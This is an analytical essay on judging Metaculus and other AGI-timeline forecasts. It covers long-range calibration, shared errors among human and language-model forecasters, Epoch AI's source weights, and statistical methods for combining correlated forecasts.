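The 2025 survey offers a small test of how much short-term forecasts reveal about when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project suggests that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on track for 2030, but people who expected human-level AI by then scored about the same as people who expected it later.

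Three of the project's staff, including Kokotajlo, finished in the top 41 of 413 forecasters. Each one's worst result relative to other forecasters came from expecting too much progress on a benchmark. They did especially well at forecasting AI progress on a test of hacking skills, which was faster than the crowd expected, and public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than it expected. Their success makes them hard to dismiss as prone to hype, but it covers only one year.

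### Beyond one year

Longer-range forecasts suggest the opposite error. In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Dillon examined 798 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions on all subjects. The crowd was very well calibrated less than a year ahead. Beyond that, events happened less often than it predicted, although few of these longer-range forecasts gave high probabilities.

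Dillon found the same tendency on an older site, PredictionBook, where it was stronger for forecasts further ahead. He fitted a correction for each time range, and the one for three to five years ahead lowered 50% to 36%. If that correction applied to the stricter AGI question, the chance of AGI by the median date of November 2030 would fall from 50% to 36%.

Dillon advised against using his formulas this way. He derived them from the forecasts of individuals on another site, many of whom had asked whether some striking thing would happen and then overestimated its chances. He suspected that people find it hard to give a low probability to a plausible story that has years to come true. An AGI forecaster could make that mistake too, but the benchmark record suggests correcting forecasts in the opposite direction, and neither set of questions closely resembles questions about AGI.

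More long-range data may help less than you would expect from the number of questions, because forecasts upset by the same event are not separate tests of a crowd. Dillon noted that hundreds of ten-year forecasts could all go wrong for the same reason, and gave the pandemic's effect on forecasts from 2015 as an example.

### Comparing errors with disagreement

Researchers can detect a steady bias from the direction of the misses, but not shared errors that vary from one question to the next. They can look for those by comparing the size of the crowd's error with the spread of its members' forecasts.

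If n unbiased forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, the squared error of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], as before. Their forecasts have an average variance of σ²(1 − ρ) around one another, because an error they share moves everyone together and creates no disagreement. Dividing gives

(error / spread)² = ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1/n

With 11 forecasters and independent errors, the typical error of the average is about 0.3 times the spread of their forecasts. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the typical error roughly equals the spread. If the typical error is three times the spread, the correlation is about 0.9.

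Guedj and Bouchaud, in *Experts' earning forecasts*, made this comparison for stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings from 1987 to 2004 in the United States, Europe and Japan. About 11 analysts followed the average US company. The error of their average forecast was typically three to ten times the spread of their forecasts, and more in some markets. A year ahead, the analysts were no more accurate than someone who assumed earnings wouldn't change, and more biased, usually towards optimism.

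Guedj and Bouchaud went too far in concluding that only copying could explain such close agreement on such inaccurate forecasts. If ten statisticians forecast the roll of a fair die, they should all say 3.5, the average roll. Their forecasts will have no spread and a typical error of 1.7, even if none of them copied another. A high ratio of error to spread shows that forecasters share their errors, but the cause could be copying, a common method or bad luck.

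Analysts still tended to make larger errors on companies they disagreed about more (correlation 0.46). But the fitted line predicted an error even where they agreed completely, so agreement did not guarantee accuracy.

Outsiders can't yet measure shared errors in AGI forecasts, and the published quartiles wouldn't be enough even after the question resolved. Murphy and colleagues report that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each account for roughly half of the variation in forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If the experts had judged their own uncertainty correctly and had no shared bias, this much disagreement would mean their errors were almost uncorrelated, so the panel's average would usually be very close to the truth. Such accuracy seems implausible, and the experts are more likely to be overconfident, which leaves room for large shared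 errors as well.

### Forecasts from language models

Forecasters who ask language models for help may share the models' mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro reports three studies of this risk. He first gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after he excluded questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. By the formula for effective numbers, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

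Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between members of human crowds. At those values, even a huge crowd is worth only about three to ten independent forecasters. The comparison with the models is rough, though, because the randomness of outcomes also makes forecasters' errors on yes-or-no questions correlated. Suppose two forecasters correctly give 70% to every event in a set. Both miss by 30 points whenever an event happens and by 70 whenever it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated.

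The second study tested whether Metaculus users had adopted the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but mostly because the models' forecasts and the crowd's later ones were both closer to the truth. After Spiro controlled for this, the crowd had moved only about 0.2 points towards the models for every ten points between its old forecast and theirs. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

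The timing is a bigger problem. Spiro compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, when many users had barely tried ChatGPT and the models he tested didn't exist yet. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how forecasters use AI in 2026.

In the third study, Spiro compared the models' bias with the crowd's across five subjects. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar (correlation 0.87), which suggests that the models had learned their biases from human writing. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with only five subjects, the change could easily be chance. On technology questions, the crowd's probabilities averaged 25 points too high before ChatGPT (16 questions) and 8 points too low afterwards (8 questions). These samples are small, but they are another sign that the crowd's bias on technology may not be stable.

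Forecasters have more reason to consult the models now, because the models have improved a lot. In a tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, on 99 questions. The professionals gave the correct outcome a probability about 1% higher, in relative terms, than the bots did, and that gap could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 22%. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

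The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes similar progress on a separate forecasting test, although more of that test's questions are still unresolved.

Good bots can still make the same errors. Among the independent bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey, nine of the ten most successful used the same model, GPT-5.4. Metaculus found that combining more than about ten bots made the team less accurate. The extra bots were weaker, but if errors were independent, adding an eleventh bot would improve the average of ten as long as its squared error was less than about twice theirs. Shared errors therefore probably explain part of the decline. One successful bot maker included xAI's model Grok because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

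Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, so they don't directly affect the AGI medians. But the prediction does include people who consult a model before forecasting. Consulting one may well make them more accurate on ordinary questions. In an experiment with 991 people, those with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. On AGI, though, a model was probably trained on the same reports and essays the forecasters have read, so a user who asks it for a second opinion may just get Cotra's or Kokotajlo's view again without knowing its source.

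## How much weight an outsider should give the median

In October 2026, Metaculus put the first general AI system about four years away. People who follow these forecasts disagree about what an outsider should do with that estimate. Some would ignore it, some would give it moderate weight because nothing better is available, and others would use it only to check a model of their own.

### Whether the median contains any information

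The case for ignoring the median is that nobody has shown that crowds can forecast this far ahead, especially for an unprecedented event. One forum commenter wrote that the AGI forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss between an earlier period and a later one. Another argued that noise is useless even when it comes from honest people.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, found little evidence on long-range forecasts. He quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised superforecasting, who wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance by five years out. In a 2023 study of slow-moving features of world politics, experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07.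 That looks better, but if the changes in question happened 8% of the time, someone who always answered 8% would have scored about the same.

This is a good reason to give the median less weight, but not to ignore it. Suppose an outsider's own guess typically misses by 20 years and the median typically misses by 30, with independent errors. The most accurate weighted average of the two still gives the median 31% of the weight. If the median typically missed by 60 years, its weight would still be 10%. Most outsiders' own guesses about AGI are poor, so even a poor median can improve them.

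Sempere also worries that forecasters learn the wrong habits from short-term questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is useful advice for next month but may be bad for the next 20 years. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, then until it happens, people who always say 0% will have a slightly better record than people who say 2%.

Defenders of the median mostly argue that the alternatives are worse. A reader who knows little about AI may otherwise get a date for AGI from a newspaper column or social media. Sempere reviews the sources that effective altruists have used, including books, think-tank reports, forum debates and prominent thinkers, and concludes that none is great and that forecasting does OK by comparison. He would still prefer a brilliant theorist on a good day, but this doesn't help an outsider who can't tell which theorists are brilliant.

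Some people who trust other forecasters give Metaculus little weight on AI risk. In 2022, a founding member of the forecasting team Samotsvety said he did so because anyone could join, and he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading one long report on the subject. He ranked a few well-informed individuals highest, then his own team, then superforecasters, and admitted he was biased about his team.

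Other readers would build their own model before looking at the median, which at least keeps the median from influencing the model. But if they extend METR's chart to get 2030 and then find that the Metaculus median is also 2030, the agreement may show only that they and the Metaculus forecasters extended the same chart.

### The weights Epoch published

The most explicit published weights come from Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*. They asked eight staff members at Epoch AI how likely each of five forecasts was to be well calibrated. They scaled each person's answers to add up to 1, averaged them across the eight people, and used the averages as weights to combine the forecasts.

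| Forecast | Average weight | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| Combined | | 57% | 2045 |

Individual staff members gave Metaculus weights from 0.14 to 0.40. The choice of weight barely changed the result because the forecasts were so similar. The combination averages the forecasts' log odds, which gives a 57% chance by 2050 with the lowest weight, 59% with the highest, and 55% without Metaculus.

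The 0.23 weight on Metaculus also applies only among the judgement-based forecasts. Wynroe and colleagues weighted formal models separately, and the combined models gave a 27% chance by 2050. Someone who trusted models and judgements equally would give Metaculus a weight of about 0.12 and put the chance at 42%. Whether to include the models would therefore matter far more than the exact weight on Metaculus. Including them would also count some evidence twice, because many of the people making judgements had already read about the models.

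The staff rated how much they trusted each forecast, not how much it adds to the others. Cotra and Karnofsky worked at the same foundation. According to Epoch AI, Samotsvety picked its members for strong performance on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. If Cotra and Karnofsky count as one source, Samotsvety and Metaculus as another, and the survey as a third, weighting the three equally lowers the chance by 2050 from 57% to 51%.

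The review used a Metaculus forecast from 11 October 2022, when 314 people had answered and the median was 2039. About 1,900 people have now answered, and the median has moved to 2030. The staff chose their weights before Metaculus published its 2023 review of its record on AI and before the Forecasting Research Institute set up its expert panel.

More importantly, the main sources disagree much more than they did in 2023, so a weight that made little difference then could now change the answer substantially. Metaculus puts AGI about four years away, while the institute's experts put it about 24 years away. If you ignore the differences between their questions and average the logarithms of those times, raising Metaculus's weight from a fifth to a half brings the combined date seven years closer.

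### Counting clusters instead of sources

One way to choose weights is to cluster the sources that probably share errors, give each cluster a weight, and divide that weight among its members.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives how much weight equally good experts should get in the two extreme cases. Independent experts each keep the weight they would have had alone, while fully redundant experts together get the weight of one. Suppose three well-calibrated experts each start from even odds and end up at 70% for AGI before 2035. A reader combining their forecasts should be 93% confident if their evidence is independent, but only 70% confident if they all relied on the same evidence.

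Dates work a little differently, because averaging identical dates gives the same date however many sources there are. Correlation between sources matters when another source disagrees. Suppose a platform median, an essay and a survey of AI-safety researchers each put AGI 6 years away, while a separately recruited panel puts it 24 years away. This example assumes that all four forecast the same event, which real sources rarely do.

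Averaging the logarithms treats doubling the remaining time as just as big a change as halving it. With equal weights, the four sources give

(6 × 6 × 6 × 24)^(1/4) ≈ 8.5 years

Treating the platform, the essay and the survey as a single source gives

(6 × 24)^(1/2) = 12 years

The truth is probably in between, since the three sources that agree are unlikely to be either independent or identical. Suppose the panel and these three sources are equally accurate on the logarithmic scale, the three sources' errors have pairwise correlation ρ, and the panel's errors are independent of theirs. The three are then worth 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent sources, so the panel should get a weight of (1 + 2ρ)/(4 + 2ρ).

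| Correlation among the three (ρ) | Weight on the panel | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8.5 years |
| 0.25 | 33% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10.4 years |
| 0.8 | 46% | 11.4 years |
| 1 | 50% | 12 years |

The choice of clusters can matter more than the correlation. If the panel consists of economists and superforecasters, and both groups say 24 years, a critic of Metaculus might count them as two sources against one, which gives an answer of 15 years. Another reader might group the platform with the panel, because both ask large groups for probabilities, and the essay with the survey, because both come from people who work on AI. That brings the answer back to 8.5 years. A third might treat the essay as original research and group only the platform and the survey, which gives 9.5 years.

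These groupings are all plausible, so a reader can easily pick the one that gives the date they already believe. They can partly guard against this by grouping the sources before looking at the dates, based on what the forecasters read, what methods they use and how they were recruited.

A cluster may also deserve more weight than a single outside source. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) points out that experts may exchange information before they report, so each forecast can already reflect what several people know. If the platform, essay and survey together have half the error variance of the panel, they should get two-thirds of the weight, and the combined forecast is 9.5 years instead of 12.

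### When the best weight is negative

With two sources, the best weights follow from how accurate each source is and how far their errors are correlated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces the method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Suppose source 1 has a typical error of σ₁ and gets weight w, while source 2 has a typical error of σ₂ and gets the rest. The variance of the combined forecast is

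w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

and it is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the version for any number of sources, assuming the forecasts are unbiased. Suppose source 1 forecasts 2031 and typically misses by 15 years, and source 2 forecasts 2035 and typically misses by 10.

| Correlation (ρ) | Weight on source 1 | Combined date |
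|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 2033.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 2034.4 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 2035.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 2035.9 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 2037.5 |
| 0.95 | −1.06 | 2039.3 |

The weight on source 1 turns negative when ρ is greater than σ₂/σ₁, which is two-thirds here. The combined date is then later than either source's date. This makes sense if the sources share an error that is larger in source 1. When both are too early, source 1 is usually the earlier of the two, so the fact that it is four years earlier here suggests that source 2 is too early as well. Palley and Soll's pivoting method uses the gap between two averages in much the same way.

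An outsider shouldn't try this with AGI forecasts. In the table, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 moves the date by more than three years, and nobody knows the correlation that precisely. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) warns that negative weights can cancel shared errors but may be unstable. Even in fields with many past outcomes, weights estimated from the data often do worse than a simple average, according to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026). The AGI questions have no outcomes yet. It is safer to give a redundant and less accurate source little or no weight than to bet against it.

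### A wider forecast or a later one

If both sources are equally accurate, the formula gives each half the weight, whatever the correlation between their errors (unless it is exactly 1, when any weights do equally well). Suppose one source forecasts 2031, the other forecasts 2039, and each typically misses by ten years. The best combined date is 2035 whether or not their errors are correlated, but its typical error rises from 7.1 years if the errors are independent to 9.5 years if their correlation is 0.8.

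If forecasters share errors, that is a reason to be less certain, but not in itself a reason to expect AGI later. Critics of the medians can easily confuse the two, because most of the other pools they might consult give later dates. In the example with four sources, discounting the three that agreed moved the answer from 8.5 years to 12 only because the panel's estimate was 24. If the panel's estimate had been 18 months, the same discount would have moved the answer from 4.2 years to 3.

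Suppose a forecast has a median of 6 years and quartiles of 3 and 12, and you widen it to allow for an error that all the forecasters share. You think there's an even chance that this error makes the forecast too short or too long by more than a factor of two. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, the quartiles move to about 2.3 and 16 years, and the median stays at 6. The chance of AGI within two years rises from 14% to 22%, and the chance that it takes more than 20 years rises from 12% to 20%. Somebody who distrusts the crowd should therefore take both very early and very late dates more seriously.

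How much to widen a real forecast depends on how much uncertainty it already includes. The Metaculus curve for general AI is fairly wide, with more than eight years between its quartiles. Some of its forecasters may have drawn wide curves because they thought everyone could be wrong together.

An outsider needs evidence that the median is too early or too late before moving it, and that evidence is mixed. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to answer, which would make the median too early. Metaculus users have also overestimated the chances of events more than a year away. But forecasters in several pools have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. An outsider who moves the median should be able to say which of these errors they are correcting for.

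### Testing the usual advice

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke advised saying whom you defer to and asking other people how they reached their dates. A commenter there suggested keeping two forecasts, one for your own impression and one for your view after taking other people's opinions into account.

Forecasters who have read the same essay collectively give it too much weight, because each of them includes it in their forecast. It could help a lot to collect the private estimates they would give without the essay, so that an outsider could count the essay just once. But if an outsider can ask only one forecaster, the more useful answer is that person's final view, which draws on both the essay and their own estimate.

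In practice, few people can forecast without being influenced by what they have read. The commenter admitted that the two views tend to blend over time. Metaculus also collects only one curve from each user, so an outsider can't recover the private estimates from the median.

Reading the reasons behind a forecast is more practical. Sempere says it has often been more meaningful for forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report containing predictions than to give predictions alone. He explains that platforms pay badly or not at all, so forecasters usually spend little time on each question. You can also see from a report which event its author has in mind. This matters because Misha Yagudin, who helped found Samotsvety, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI".

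Reasons are especially useful for grouping forecasters into clusters, since two who cite the same chart probably belong together. They also show what would change a forecaster's mind. The commenter on Clarke's post warned that people who replace their own model with an expert's date no longer know which events should make them revise that date.

But an outsider who reads forecasters' reasons may simply agree with the best writer. The people who explain themselves may also be unrepresentative, as on Metaculus, where many of the top forecasters rarely commented. It's probably better to use the reasons to work out what the sources have in common than to judge a technical argument that experts disagree about.

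Sempere also considers weighting people's long-range forecasts by their accuracy on short-term questions about AI, but calls this a "Faustian bargain" because short-term skill may not carry over. An easy version would be to publish the AGI forecasts of the best short-term AI forecasters on Metaculus. This would be worth doing but might not settle much, since people with early and late dates differed little in short-term accuracy in AI Digest's survey. The result would also depend on who counted as a good forecaster, because Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters gave very different forecasts.

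Some people who don't trust the level of the median still pay attention to its changes. This is reasonable if the median's bias is steady. If it was eight years too early in July 2026 and still eight years too early in October, the bias doesn't affect the difference between the two readings.

Other errors only partly cancel when one reading is subtracted from another. Suppose the median typically misses by ten years, and its errors in July and October have a correlation of 0.98. The change between the two readings then has a typical error of two years, about as large as the actual fall on the stricter question. New forecasters can also move the median without anyone changing their mind, as may have happened in April 2022. Before reading much into a change, an outsider should check whether many new forecasters joined and whether the "weakly general" question moved in the same direction.

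A change in the median is most useful to people who haven't been following AI, because they can learn from it that something may have happened. Someone who has already revised their own forecast because of the news behind the change would be counting the same evidence twice if they revised it again because the median moved.
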